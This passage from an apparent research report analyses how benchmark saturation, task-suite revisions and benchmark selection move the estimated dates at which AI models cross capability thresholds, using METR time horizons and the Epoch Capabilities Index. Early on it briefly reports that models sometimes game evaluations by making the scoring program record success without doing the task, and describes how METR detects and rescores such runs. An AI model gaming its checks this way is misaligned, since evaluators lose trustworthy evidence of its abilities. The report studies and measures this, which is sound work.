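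The distinction between tasks and analysis matters less to someone applying a fixed threshold. A threshold of eight hours also lies inside METR's published interval for Opus 4.6, so a change of method can reverse the judgment of whether the model has crossed it without contradicting that interval.

### The suite after Opus 4.6

Later models went past the range that the suite can measure. METR put the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", which *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* described as the upper edge of METR's range. On the standard analysis, this lower bound is enough to show that a model is over an eight-hour threshold. It does not show whether the model is over a 40-hour threshold, so a developer cannot use it to rule that out.

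Even whether Mythos Preview crosses the eight-hour threshold depends on the analysis. If the private-only and noise adjustments shortened its horizon as much as they shortened Opus 4.6's, it would fall from 16 hours to about seven. That estimate may be too low, because much of the reduction for Opus 4.6 came from its unusual results on five tasks.

Models sometimes cheat by making the scoring program record a success without doing the task. METR looks for such runs with language models, keyword searches and human reviewers, and rescores them where necessary. In June 2026, METR obtained three different time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model had cheated, and did not consider the figures robust. Because so few hard tasks are left, the scoring of a few runs can greatly change the horizon, and therefore whether a model is judged to have crossed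 a threshold.

Harder tasks are the obvious remedy, but they take time and money to build. Two timed human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take specialists 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars. Models may also saturate the new tasks before developers finish building them.

On November 20, 2026, METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which evaluated public models on abilities relevant to speeding up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added more open-ended tasks, as well as tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, while models remained weaker at work that needs judgement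 than at coding.

In one of the new tasks, models designed evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Current models could still improve a lot on tasks like these, so the tasks should stay informative for longer. However, the long tasks may bring back the noise problem if their lengths are estimated rather than measured from timed attempts.

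### How common saturation is

METR's experience is fairly common. In *When AI benchmarks plateau* (2026), Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues examined 60 widely used language-model benchmarks and found signs of saturation in nearly half. Older benchmarks were more often saturated. Benchmarks compiled by experts resisted saturation better than crowdsourced ones, but keeping the test data hidden made no difference.

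Keeping a benchmark's questions and answers private stops a developer from training on them, which protects against one kind of misleading score, but it does not make the questions harder for a more capable model. METR's suite saturated even though about 85% of its tasks are private.

### Inferring ability from transcripts

A developer with a saturated benchmark still has transcripts, the full records of how each model reached its answers. Two models that solve the same problem may differ in how directly they solve it, how they use tools, or how often they make mistakes along the way. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by researchers at LASR Labs, the UK's AI Security Institute and other institutions, tests whether such differences can show which model is more capable.

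The researchers simulated saturation with past models and benchmarks in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. They grouped models by the half-year of their release and used each group to predict the abilities of the next. They counted a question as saturated if the three strongest models of the earlier group had all answered it correctly. They gave the prediction methods only correct answers to saturated questions, up to 100 per domain, so the methods could not infer a model's ability from its mistakes. The researchers then used item response theory to measure each new model's actual ability on the harder questions.

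The most successful method was pairwise judging. The researchers gave a language model two correct transcripts for the same problem and had it choose which came from the more capable model. They presented each pair in both orders, in case it tended to choose whichever came first. They already knew the abilities of the older models, so they used comparisons among those models to work out how to convert the judge's choices into differences in ability. They then placed each new model on the scale by comparing it with the older ones.

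Across 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, pairwise judging had a mean squared error of 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that used only scores. Grading each transcript separately, or predicting from features such as its length, did not reliably beat the baseline. The improvement from pairwise judging was clearest in coding, where the error fell from 2.14 to 0.14, and in cybersecurity, from 1.39 to 0.26. In science and mathematics, the improvements were not statistically significant.

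These errors can be converted roughly into time. In coding, the ability of the best model in the sample rose by 0.79 units between the two half-years, so the judge's typical error of 0.37 units equals a little under three months of progress. In cybersecurity, the typical error equals a little under four months. This accuracy is useful for a benchmark that no longer separates strong models at all, but it is too coarse to date a crossing to within a few weeks.

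The baseline was also easy to beat. Because every model had answered all the observed questions correctly, the researchers assigned each new model the average ability of the previous half-year's models, which amounts to predicting no progress. A forecast that extended the recent trend would have been harder to beat.

Pairwise judging is harder with closed models because companies often hide the reasoning. When the researchers removed the reasoning from the transcripts, the judge's error rose three- to fourfold in coding, cybersecurity and science. Removing the record of tool use raised the error about as much in cybersecurity but did not change it in coding. Even without the reasoning, pairwise judging beat the baseline on all six closed models tested in coding, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Its error did not grow when the new models were further ahead of the old ones, which is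 encouraging because developers would use the method mainly at the frontier.

The method is much less reliable when a new type of model appears. The researchers tested it once in science and once in mathematics for every half-year from early 2024 to early 2026, and in four of the ten tests it failed to improve on the baseline. The worst case in mathematics came in early 2025 with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The judge's error was 6.20 for these models, compared with 0.24 for older types of model released in the same half-year.

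The judge rated the reasoning models 2.1 to 3.0 units below their measured ability in mathematics, which is more than the best model's gain of about 1.5 units in that half-year. Hiding the reasoning text roughly halved the error, so the unfamiliar style of the transcripts was at most part of the problem. A developer relying on this method at the time would have dated a mathematics threshold too late, during a half-year when ability was rising unusually fast.

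## How the mix of benchmarks sets the level and slope of an index

An index's scores, and how fast they rise, depend on which benchmarks it includes. The Epoch Capabilities Index is a good one to examine because Epoch AI publishes the method, the list of benchmarks and some results of refitting the scale with some benchmarks left out.

### From a table of scores to one number

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. About four-fifths of the possible model-benchmark pairs had no score. The method gives each model a single ability and each benchmark an S-shaped curve with its own difficulty $d$ and slope $k$, then finds the values that best fit all the scores together. Two models can be compared without sharing a benchmark if a third model shares at least one benchmark with each of them.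 The fit doesn't use release dates, so any upward trend over time comes from the scores.

Benchmark slopes vary a lot. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the public scale, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. To go from 20% to 80%, a model has to gain about 35 points on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI. At 14 points a year, the frontier would take two and a half years to make that gain on WeirdML and eleven months on ARC-AGI.

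The slopes also determine how much each benchmark counts. Under Epoch AI's assumptions about noise, a score's weight in estimating ability is proportional to $k^2\,p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the expected score. If the two benchmarks are equally noisy, ARC-AGI counts about seven times as much as WeirdML for a model near their shared difficulty. A benchmark on which a model scores 95% counts about a fifth as much as it would at 50%, so saturated benchmarks lose most of their influence even if they stay in the index. In Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology*, by contrast, people choose the weights based on how often each capability comes up in a field such as law or finance.

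The scores determine only relative distances. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does doubling every ability and difficulty while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed the scale by giving one benchmark, a common-sense test called WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that raw scale, GPT-5 scored 2.65. For the public index, Epoch AI sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, though it may use other anchors later, according to its *FAQ*.

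The index fixes the gap between its two anchor models at 20 points, so changing the benchmarks cannot alter the average pace between them. It instead changes how much of the raw scale each point covers. Suppose new benchmarks put the anchors 10% further apart on the raw scale but leave Claude Fable 5's raw lead over GPT-5 unchanged. Claude Fable 5's public score would fall from 162.48 to 161.35, a drop equal to 30 days of progress at 14 points a year.

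In *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the upper anchor of 150 was GPT-5 on medium reasoning effort. Epoch AI now takes each model's best score on every benchmark across all settings, so 150 probably represents a slightly stronger system than it did at launch.

### Two models and three benchmarks

One benchmark can determine which model is ahead, as in this invented example with three benchmarks. Each has a slope of 0.1, so a score of 62% implies an ability about 5 points above the benchmark's difficulty, and 73% implies about 10 points above.

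| Benchmark | Difficulty | Model A's score | Ability implied for A | Model B's score | Ability implied for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 145 | 62% | 150 | 50% | 145 |
| Science | 150 | 50% | 150 | 38% | 145 |
| Coding | 155 | 38% | 150 | 73% | 165 |
| Average | | | 150 | | 151.7 |

With all benchmarks weighted equally, model B leads model A by 1.7 points, or 43 days of progress at 14 points a year. Without the coding benchmark, A leads by 5 points, or 130 days. If the threshold is 151, B crosses it on the full suite, but neither model crosses it without the coding benchmark.

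A steeper coding benchmark would help B even more. If its slope were 0.2, the same coding scores would imply a smaller difference in ability, but the benchmark would have roughly four times the weight of each of the others. B's lead would double to 3.3 points. (The example holds the difficulties fixed. In a full refit they would move too.)

Real models have profiles like B's. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models scored higher on SWE-bench Verified, the set of software problems, than their overall ability would predict, and lower on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the reverse. Adding a coding benchmark to the index will therefore tend to make a Claude model reach a given score earlier, and adding an image benchmark will tend to make it reach that score later.

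In 2024, Zhang and Hardt described a general version of this problem, a trade-off between diversity and stability in suites of many tasks. They found that the more the ranking of models differs from task to task, the more easily a minor change to the suite alters the overall ranking. A suite of near-identical coding tests would give a very stable ranking, but a developer couldn't learn much about biology from it.

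### What moved when benchmarks were left out

Ho and colleagues refitted their scale 100 times, each time leaving out a random selection of benchmarks, and measured how fast ability rose in each version. They also tested the effect of adding the sparse data from before 2023. The last column below shows how long it would take at each pace to reach a threshold 0.4 raw units away, which is roughly 10 points on the public index.

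| Data in the fit | Raw units gained per year | Time to gain 0.4 units |
|---|---|---|
| All benchmarks, models since 2023 | 0.55 | 265 days |
| Random selections, median | 0.54 | 270 days |
| Random selections, low end of 95% range | 0.43 | 340 days |
| Random selections, high end of 95% range | 0.64 | 228 days |
| All benchmarks, earlier models added | 0.42 | 348 days |

The median hardly moved, which is good evidence that no single benchmark produces the upward trend. But two selections of benchmarks could put the crossing almost four months apart. That range is about as wide as the statistical uncertainty in the trend, which Ho and colleagues estimate at 0.45 to 0.67 units a year.

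Random removal is also a mild test, since it tends to leave the balance of subjects roughly unchanged. A developer who assembles a suite from its favourite benchmarks isn't choosing at random. Ho and colleagues came closer to that case by comparing nine benchmarks on which a leading AI company had publicly reported a score with ten on which none had. All nineteen were from 2024 or later.

Models' measured ability was 0.12 units higher on the first group. That gap equals 80 days of progress at the average pace since 2023, or 64 days at the faster pace that Ho and colleagues measured from April 2024. The gap could mean that companies tune their models to the benchmarks they report, but random splits of the same benchmarks produced a gap that large roughly a fifth of the time. The cause matters little for a fixed threshold, because choosing between two reasonable suites of nine or ten benchmarks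 can shift the date at which models reached it by two months.

Using a different benchmark to fix the scale had little effect on the estimated abilities, as did a modest change in the minimum number of benchmarks required per model. Dividing the benchmarks differently can matter more. The method treats each benchmark as a single item, so splitting one into two halves of similar difficulty nearly doubles its weight, even though the questions are the same.

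A stable ranking does not guarantee a stable scale. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a similar scale from 4,605 scores to measure how fast the price of a given level of AI ability is falling. Zhu then left out six of the ten benchmarks that linked older models to newer ones, because their results suggested that some models might have been trained on the questions. The ranking of models barely changed, with a correlation of 0.998.

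The distances between models changed enough to affect the prices. With the ability estimates treated as exact, the annual fall in price went from 59% to 32%. In Zhu's main analysis, which allows for errors in those estimates, the change was smaller and could have been zero. The change of benchmarks would probably not have affected a threshold such as "at least as able as GPT-5", which depends only on the ranking, but a threshold ten points above GPT-5 also depends on the distances.

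### Why new benchmarks look too hard

Companies and researchers add hard benchmarks to an index to replace saturated ones, but at first there is little data for estimating how hard the new ones are. If the best model has an ability of 150 and scores 5% on a new benchmark, several curves relating ability to score pass through that point.

| Slope of the curve | Implied difficulty | Predicted score at an ability of 160 |
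|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 179 | 13% |
| 0.2 | 165 | 28% |
| 0.3 | 160 | 51% |

The highest and lowest difficulties in the table are almost 20 points apart. At 14 points a year, a forecaster using the same result could get dates about 17 months apart for when models would score 50%, depending on which of the two difficulties they used.

Ho and colleagues think they overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most of the scores lie on the flat part of the curve. Higher scores from later models show how steep the curve is and allow the fit to correct the difficulty estimate. Until then, the error has little effect on the models' index scores, since a benchmark on which every model scores 5% has little weight. It has a larger effect on forecasts of when models will master that benchmark.

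Mistakes in the questions have a related effect. Epoch AI found errors in 40% of the questions in the first version of FrontierMath Tier 4, and it now rescales the old scores so that the highest achievable score counts as 100%. A raw score of 5% becomes 8%, 30% becomes 50%, and 50% becomes 83%. With a slope of 0.2 and fixed difficulty, these changes raise the implied ability by about 3, 4 and 8 points, respectively.

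A refit would cancel much of this by lowering the benchmark's difficulty, but not all of it, because the correction is larger for stronger models. Correcting an old error can therefore make the newest models look further ahead of the rest.

### Past scores keep changing

All results are fitted jointly, so a new result can change a benchmark's estimated difficulty and therefore the scores of models tested on it years earlier. The list of benchmarks has also grown, from 38 in the paper by Ho and colleagues to 41 in an earlier edition of Epoch AI's *Overview* and 59 in Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, which covers 264 models.

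At a rate of 14 points a year, the recent revisions to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro are equal to 39 and 11 days of progress, respectively. The actual shift in a crossing date can be larger, because it depends on which models score close to the threshold. For example, if Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.03 points higher, the date when Anthropic crossed 150 would be 73 days earlier.

The date when OpenAI crossed 150 is much less open to revision, because GPT-5 is an anchor and stays at exactly 150 in every edition. A refit could still make the date earlier by pushing an older OpenAI model above 150, but it can't make it later than GPT-5's release. Even a slightly higher cut-off removes that limit. At 150.1, the date would depend on the score of GPT-5 Pro, which scored about half a point more than GPT-5 and came out about two months later, and Epoch AI can revise that score.

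Models can also enter the table late. Epoch AI leaves out any model that doesn't have at least four scores between 10% and 90%, after adjusting for guessing and known errors. This rule keeps out poorly measured models, but it could exclude a very strong one. A model that scored over 90% on everything except three hard benchmarks would have no ECI score and couldn't count as the first model over a cut-off until someone tested it on a fourth hard one.

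Ho and colleagues compared their estimates of model ability with METR's time horizons, which were not among their 38 benchmarks, and the two agreed well. METR's horizons are now one of the index's 59 inputs, so agreement between the index and the horizons is no longer fully independent evidence, though one input among 59 probably has a small effect.

### Whether one number is enough

Ho and colleagues use a single number because it is simple and predicts well, though they accept that it can't describe everything a model can do. Their estimates of model ability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data for the same comparison. Six benchmarks did better than the index, but each had at most 13 models in common with METR, and high correlations are easier to get with so few models.

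Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tested the idea on a July 2026 leaderboard, using 96 model versions with scores on all twelve benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid professional work or tasks that need tools. Zhu used factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying quantities that could explain why many scores rise and fall together.

When Zhu extracted three such factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared. It was closely related to release date, as expected if newer models are better at nearly everything. Removing the part of each score that release date could predict lowered the first factor's share to 59.6%. The size of that drop is very uncertain, with a 95% interval running from a fall of 32.7 percentage points to a rise of 5.3.

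This matters for crossing dates because the question is often which of several models released within a few months crossed a threshold first. A general index works best for comparing models from different years. Among models of the same age, the shared upward trend doesn't help distinguish them, and differences in specialization matter more.

Zhu also predicted each model's score on one benchmark from its scores on the other eleven. On the four professional benchmarks, a simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. This improvement was small but statistically clear with linear methods, which fitted best, and it reversed with decision-tree methods, which fitted worse. A single number therefore captures most of what the benchmarks have in common and misses only a modest amount on average. But the average is a poor guide to an unusual model,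 and a specialized model could be the first to cross a threshold for a dangerous skill.

The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises a different objection. It accepts that an index can rank models roughly correctly but denies that a one-point gain means the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. The distances between models are determined by the S-shaped curve, which Epoch AI chose by convention.

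Ho and colleagues' own tests give this some support. They replaced the S-shaped curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it predicted scores about equally well. On the straight line, going from 80% to 90% takes the same gain in ability as going from 50% to 60%. On the S-shaped curve it takes twice the gain, so with a slope of 0.2 and a pace of 14 points a year, going from 80% to 90% takes 106 days and going from 50% to 60% takes 53. According to the essay, however, the choice of curve mostly affects fine detail, since the ECI has a correlation of about 0.97 with a simple ranking of the models.

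A larger concern in the essay is how researchers choose benchmarks. They build new tests to distinguish between the models available at the time, and many of the tests since 2024 involve mathematics, coding or multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models do best. A suite with more of these tests measures something closer to those models' strengths. Benchmarks from 2024 onwards also have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as those of older benchmarks. Part of the faster progress that the ECI shows from 2024 could therefore come from the change in the suite.

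METR's results speed up at about the same time, but according to the essay, METR's suite may have the same flaw, so the agreement may not be independent confirmation. The easiest quarter of its tasks are mostly very short software actions, and the rest are mostly longer tasks, on which a small gain in ability changes the score more. The acceleration appears at about the point where models move from the short tasks to the longer ones. The essay calls the evidence for this explanation far from conclusive. The explanation is also hard to test, because reasoning models and the new benchmarks arrived together.

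The argument about the scale makes little difference for a threshold that models have already reached. Stretching part of the scale moves the threshold along with the models' scores, so the same model still crosses it first. The argument matters much more when a developer extrapolates a trend or compares the pace of progress in two periods, because both calculations assume that one point represents the same gain in capability everywhere on the scale.

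### A different domain gives a different date

Safety frameworks usually set thresholds for particular abilities, such as cyberattack, so a general index is often the wrong one. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index but recalculates each model's ability using only the benchmarks in one field, such as mathematics or software engineering. The domain scores are on the same scale as the general scores, so the gap between a model's two scores shows how much the choice of benchmarks matters for that model.

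For cybersecurity, Epoch AI had to add benchmarks that are not in the general index. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen benchmarks into a cyber index, and most of them test whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. On this index, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organizations on April 7, 2026, was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The trend would have reached the same level around November 2026, with a 90% interval of July 2026 to May 2027. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months.

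Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 scored about the same in many early comparisons. Some of these used an earlier version of Mythos Preview, which really was close to GPT-5.5 in capability. Others used benchmarks on which both models were already near the maximum score. The gap became clear only with new benchmarks, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym, in which models have to build attacks from real flaws in widely used software. A developer who relied on the older benchmarks could have concluded that Mythos Preview was no more capable than GPT-5.5.

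The cyber index also depends on choices unrelated to the models. The UK's AI Security Institute sorts a set of hacking challenges into four levels of difficulty, and Epoch AI enters each level as a separate benchmark. This is reasonable because the levels differ in difficulty, but it probably gives the institute's challenges more weight than a single combined score would. Epoch AI also had to leave out a result that favoured Mythos Preview, because the institute hadn't published the average progress that the index requires. Mythos Preview completed one of the institute's simulated attacks in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed every time.

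Time horizons vary by domain too. According to the essay on the y-axis, many other fields show exponential growth like that in METR's results, though the measurements are less rigorous. If horizons doubled every 129 days in every field, but models' horizon in some other field were always a tenth as long as in software, they would reach an eight-hour threshold there 429 days later. A developer who used METR's software tasks to judge that field would declare the crossing more than a year too soon.

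Even "cybersecurity" may be too broad a domain. Finding an unknown flaw is a different skill from exploiting a known one, and Epoch AI found no unsaturated public benchmark for finding flaws in source code. The other evidence, the number of serious flaws on record, is hard to interpret. Across 21 organizations, that number was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in usage credits for the search, so the rise could reflect more searching as well as a better model.

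Earlier systems may already have been good at finding flaws. Before Mythos Preview examined curl, a heavily audited piece of software for transferring data, its maintainers had reportedly used several AI tools to check the code. Mythos Preview found one further flaw, of low severity, and raised four false alarms. April 2026 is a plausible crossing date for a threshold that covers building attacks, but an earlier model may have crossed a threshold for finding flaws without any benchmark showing it.

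## Adding tasks to a suite that is already in use

When strong models approach a suite's ceiling, the evaluator has to add harder tasks, but existing thresholds and trends still refer to the old tasks. METR documented its January 2026 revision unusually well by publishing old and new scores for the same models, so readers can calculate how far crossing dates move when only the measurement changes.

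### The new suite

METR removed 15 of the original 170 tasks, changed 53 and added 73. It generally removed or changed tasks because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring had errors, or models could easily cheat on them. The new suite has 228 tasks, of which 102 have the same definition and human time as before, so more than half are new or changed.

All the additions came from HCAST, METR's collection of 189 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. The original suite used 97 of these, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). METR added the 73 new tasks after they passed its quality checks. Only 19 HCAST tasks have never appeared in either suite, so METR has few left for another revision of this kind.

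The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR has human times for only 5 of the 31, one fewer than before, and relies on estimates for the other 26. It pays contractors $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses of $25 to $150 an hour, so timing one eight-hour attempt can cost $600 to $2,000. If the estimates are 50% too long, a horizon that depends entirely on them is also 50% too long. At a doubling time of 131 days, that would make the date at which a system is judged to cross a threshold 77 days too early.

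### The effect of the new software

At the same time, METR switched its evaluation software from Vivaria, which it built in 2023, to Inspect, which the UK's AI Security Institute developed. Because scores depend on the scaffold, the switch could have changed them even if the tasks had stayed the same.

To separate the two effects, METR ran three models on both sets of tasks in both systems. The table gives their 50% time horizons in minutes.

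| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

The choice of software hardly mattered on the new tasks, but GPT-4o and o3 did better with Vivaria on the old ones. METR compared the results task by task and found both differences statistically significant. METR suspects these two models were somewhat sensitive to the prompts and tools Vivaria gave them.

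METR also ran two newer models on the old tasks in both systems. With Inspect, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 289 to 270. The switch shortened horizons by an average of about 6% across all five models. METR attributes most of the change in its published scores to the tasks and to random variation between runs, and only a small share to the software.

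How much the new tasks change an individual model's horizon is still uncertain. They lengthened o3's horizon by 23% when measured with Vivaria and by 53% with Inspect. At a doubling time of 131 days, those increases correspond to 40 and 80 days of progress.

### Old models fell and new models rose

METR's main table gives old and new horizons for seven models.

| Model | Old suite (minutes) | New suite (minutes) | Change |
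|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Six of the seven new values lie inside the confidence intervals that METR published for the old ones. The exception is the later version of GPT-4, whose old interval started at 4.0 minutes.

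Lower scores for old models and higher scores for recent ones make the trend steeper. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for models since 2024. METR describes the first change as 20% faster progress. The doubling time did fall by roughly 20%, but the number of doublings per year rose by 26%, from 2.2 to 2.8.

From the first version of GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, the time horizon doubles 5.7 times on the old suite and 6.5 times on the new one. About four-fifths of the difference comes from GPT-4's score, which fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5. The steeper trend is therefore rather weak evidence of faster progress, because both of GPT-4's scores are in the range where task length hardly affects difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian suggest that even a jump from 4 minutes to 15 may be quite small,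 so GPT-4's lower score could reflect a very small difference in measured ability.

The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, partly because METR didn't run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new tasks and used their old scores in both trends. Because those three scores stayed the same while GPT-4's fell, progress looks slower before GPT-4 and faster after it, and a single straight line averages the two. METR found the line fitted slightly less well than before.

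If the new tasks had halved the horizons of the three oldest models, as they roughly did for GPT-4, the doubling time since 2019 would be about 182 days. But the old scores may be a reasonable substitute for new ones. The horizons of models that weak probably depend mostly on the 66 very short tasks that Kwa and colleagues wrote for the original suite, and the tasks METR added all came from HCAST.

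### Why the tasks made a difference

METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and so reflect a slightly different trend. It calls this shift a natural consequence of updating the suite without a rigid rule for selecting tasks. It still considers the new suite enough of an improvement to justify slightly changing what the time horizon measures.

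Time horizons depend on the suite because some one-hour tasks are much harder for AI than others. Nguyen and Fithian's definition makes the dependence explicit. For a model $j$ and tasks drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, the success curve is

$$p_j(t) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\text{success of } j \mid \text{human time} = t\big]$$

Adding tasks to a suite changes its task distribution, which changes the fitted curve and therefore the model's time horizon, even if every human completion time is exact and the model has not changed.

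METR's results are what one would expect if the new short tasks were hard for their length and the new long tasks were easy for theirs. Overestimating how long the long tasks take could produce the same pattern among those tasks. Repairs to faulty tasks may also have contributed, since every model fails a task with a broken scoring program, and fixing it helps only the models that can do the work.

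The revision changed the trend by more than the usual sources of error would suggest. It shortened the doubling time since 2023 by 21%, from 165 days to 131, whereas ErnestScribbler could not move METR's doubling time by more than 10% by allowing for uncertainty in human times. METR points out that the new estimate lies inside the old interval of 129 to 211 days. However, the old estimate lies just outside the new interval of 107 to 161 days.

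Those intervals also describe how much the estimate might vary with an entirely new set of tasks. The two suites share many tasks, so their estimates should agree more closely than the intervals imply. However, METR fitted the two trends to overlapping but different sets of models, which may account for some of the change.

### Crossing dates that moved

The revision moved some past crossing dates by more than three months and left others unchanged. The dates below are calculated from METR's January 2026 values, which predate its March correction to its curve-fitting. They cover only models that METR scored.

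| 50% horizon required | First model on the old suite | First model on the new suite | Change in date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | GPT-4 (March 14, 2023) | GPT-4o (May 13, 2024) | 14 months later |
| 1 hour | o3 (April 16, 2025) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 24, 2025) | 51 days earlier |
| 90 minutes | o3 (April 16, 2025) | o3 (April 16, 2025) | none |
| 2 hours | GPT-5 (August 7, 2025) | o3 (April 16, 2025) | 113 days earlier |
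| 3 hours | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 24, 2025) | GPT-5 (August 7, 2025) | 109 days earlier |
| 4 hours | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 24, 2025) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 24, 2025) | none |

Several of these crossings are very close. METR's main table puts o3 at 121 minutes, just over the two-hour line, but the software comparison puts it at 116 or 119, which would make GPT-5 the first model to cross. After rounding, Claude 3.7 Sonnet is at exactly 60 minutes and GPT-4o at exactly 5. GPT-5 passes three hours by a wider margin, 34 minutes, but a 16% cut would put it back under, and the March correction shortened recent horizons by up to 20%.

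The new suite changes the crossing date for 44% of thresholds between one hour and 289 minutes (the old suite's highest score), if thresholds are equally likely on a logarithmic scale. The average change is 102 days for those thresholds and 45 days for all thresholds in the range. The smooth formula gives about 50 days, based on the typical rise of 30% in the horizons of o3, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. As with the ECI, the formula is about right on average but wrong for most individual thresholds.

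### Projecting to a working month

For a threshold that no model has reached, the new suite changes both the starting point and the assumed pace of a projection. One example is a projection from Opus 4.5's release on November 24, 2025, to a horizon of 167 hours, the working month that Malo and colleagues use. Opus 4.5 is 5.1 doublings short of that threshold on the old suite and 5.0 short on the new one. These projections also use the January values.

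| Trend fitted to models since | Old suite | New suite | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | August 2028 | July 2028 | 25 days |
| 2023 | March 2028 | September 2027 | 196 days |
| 2024 | June 2027 | February 2027 | 117 days |

Most of the difference between the suites' dates comes from their doubling times. For the trend since 2023, Opus 4.5's higher score brings the date forward by 24 days, and the shorter doubling time accounts for the other 171 days, approximately.

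The choice of fitting window changes the crossing date more than the choice of suite does, so a forecaster who wanted an early or late date could get it more easily by changing the window. Starting the trend in 2024 instead of 2023 brings the crossing forward by 289 days on the old suite and 210 days on the new one. Starting in 2024 instead of 2019 brings it forward by 445 days on the old suite and 536 days on the new one.

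Neither a short nor a long window is obviously correct. A short window follows recent progress more closely but contains fewer models, and METR gives no confidence interval for its trend since 2024. A long window has more data, but using it assumes that progress in 2019 is evidence about progress now.

The date is far from certain even with one suite and one window. Under METR's interval for the new doubling time since 2023, the crossing could fall anywhere from May 2027 to February 2028, and that range treats Opus 4.5's score as exact. The bands on Malo and colleagues' projection reflect variation between models but not uncertainty in METR's choice of tasks. The revision suggests that the choice of tasks can add several months of uncertainty.

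The March correction would probably push all of these projected dates later.

### Linking old scores to new ones

Exam designers who write new questions each year have long faced the same problem, because they must decide whether a score of 60 this year represents the same ability as a score of 60 last year. Placing the two sets of scores on one scale is called linking, or equating when the two tests are similar enough for their scores to be interchangeable.

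One method is to use some of the same questions in both years. If this year's students do no better on the repeated questions but worse on the rest, then the new questions are harder. If they do better on the repeated questions, the students are more able. Another method is to give both tests to the same people and match up their scores.

METR has enough data for either method. Its seven models with scores on both suites are equivalent to students who took both exams. A standard linear link assumes that the logarithms of the old and new horizons follow a straight line:

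$$\log h_{\text{new}} = A \log h_{\text{old}} + B$$

$A$ is the standard deviation of the new logarithms divided by that of the old ones, and $B$ makes their averages match. For METR's seven models, $A$ is about 1.27, so one doubling on the old suite corresponds to 1.27 doublings on the new one. Dividing the old doubling time of 165 days by 1.27 gives 130 days, almost exactly the new suite's doubling time.

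The same line converts old cut-offs into new ones.

| Cut-off on the old suite | Equivalent on the new suite | First model over it on the new suite |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.6 minutes | GPT-4 |
| 1 hour | 60.5 minutes | o3 |
| 2 hours | 2 h 26 min | GPT-5 |
| 3 hours | 4 h 5 min | Claude Opus 4.5 |

In all four cases, the conversion gives the same crossing date as the old suite. A developer who meant "three hours on METR's original tasks" should therefore have raised the cut-off to about four hours when METR changed the suite. Leaving it at three hours made the threshold stricter, because less able models could reach it.

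Converting a threshold keeps its old meaning, which may not be the better one. If the new tasks represent real software work more accurately, a developer may prefer to keep the three-hour threshold and accept the earlier date. Knowing the equivalent cut-off lets the developer make that decision openly.

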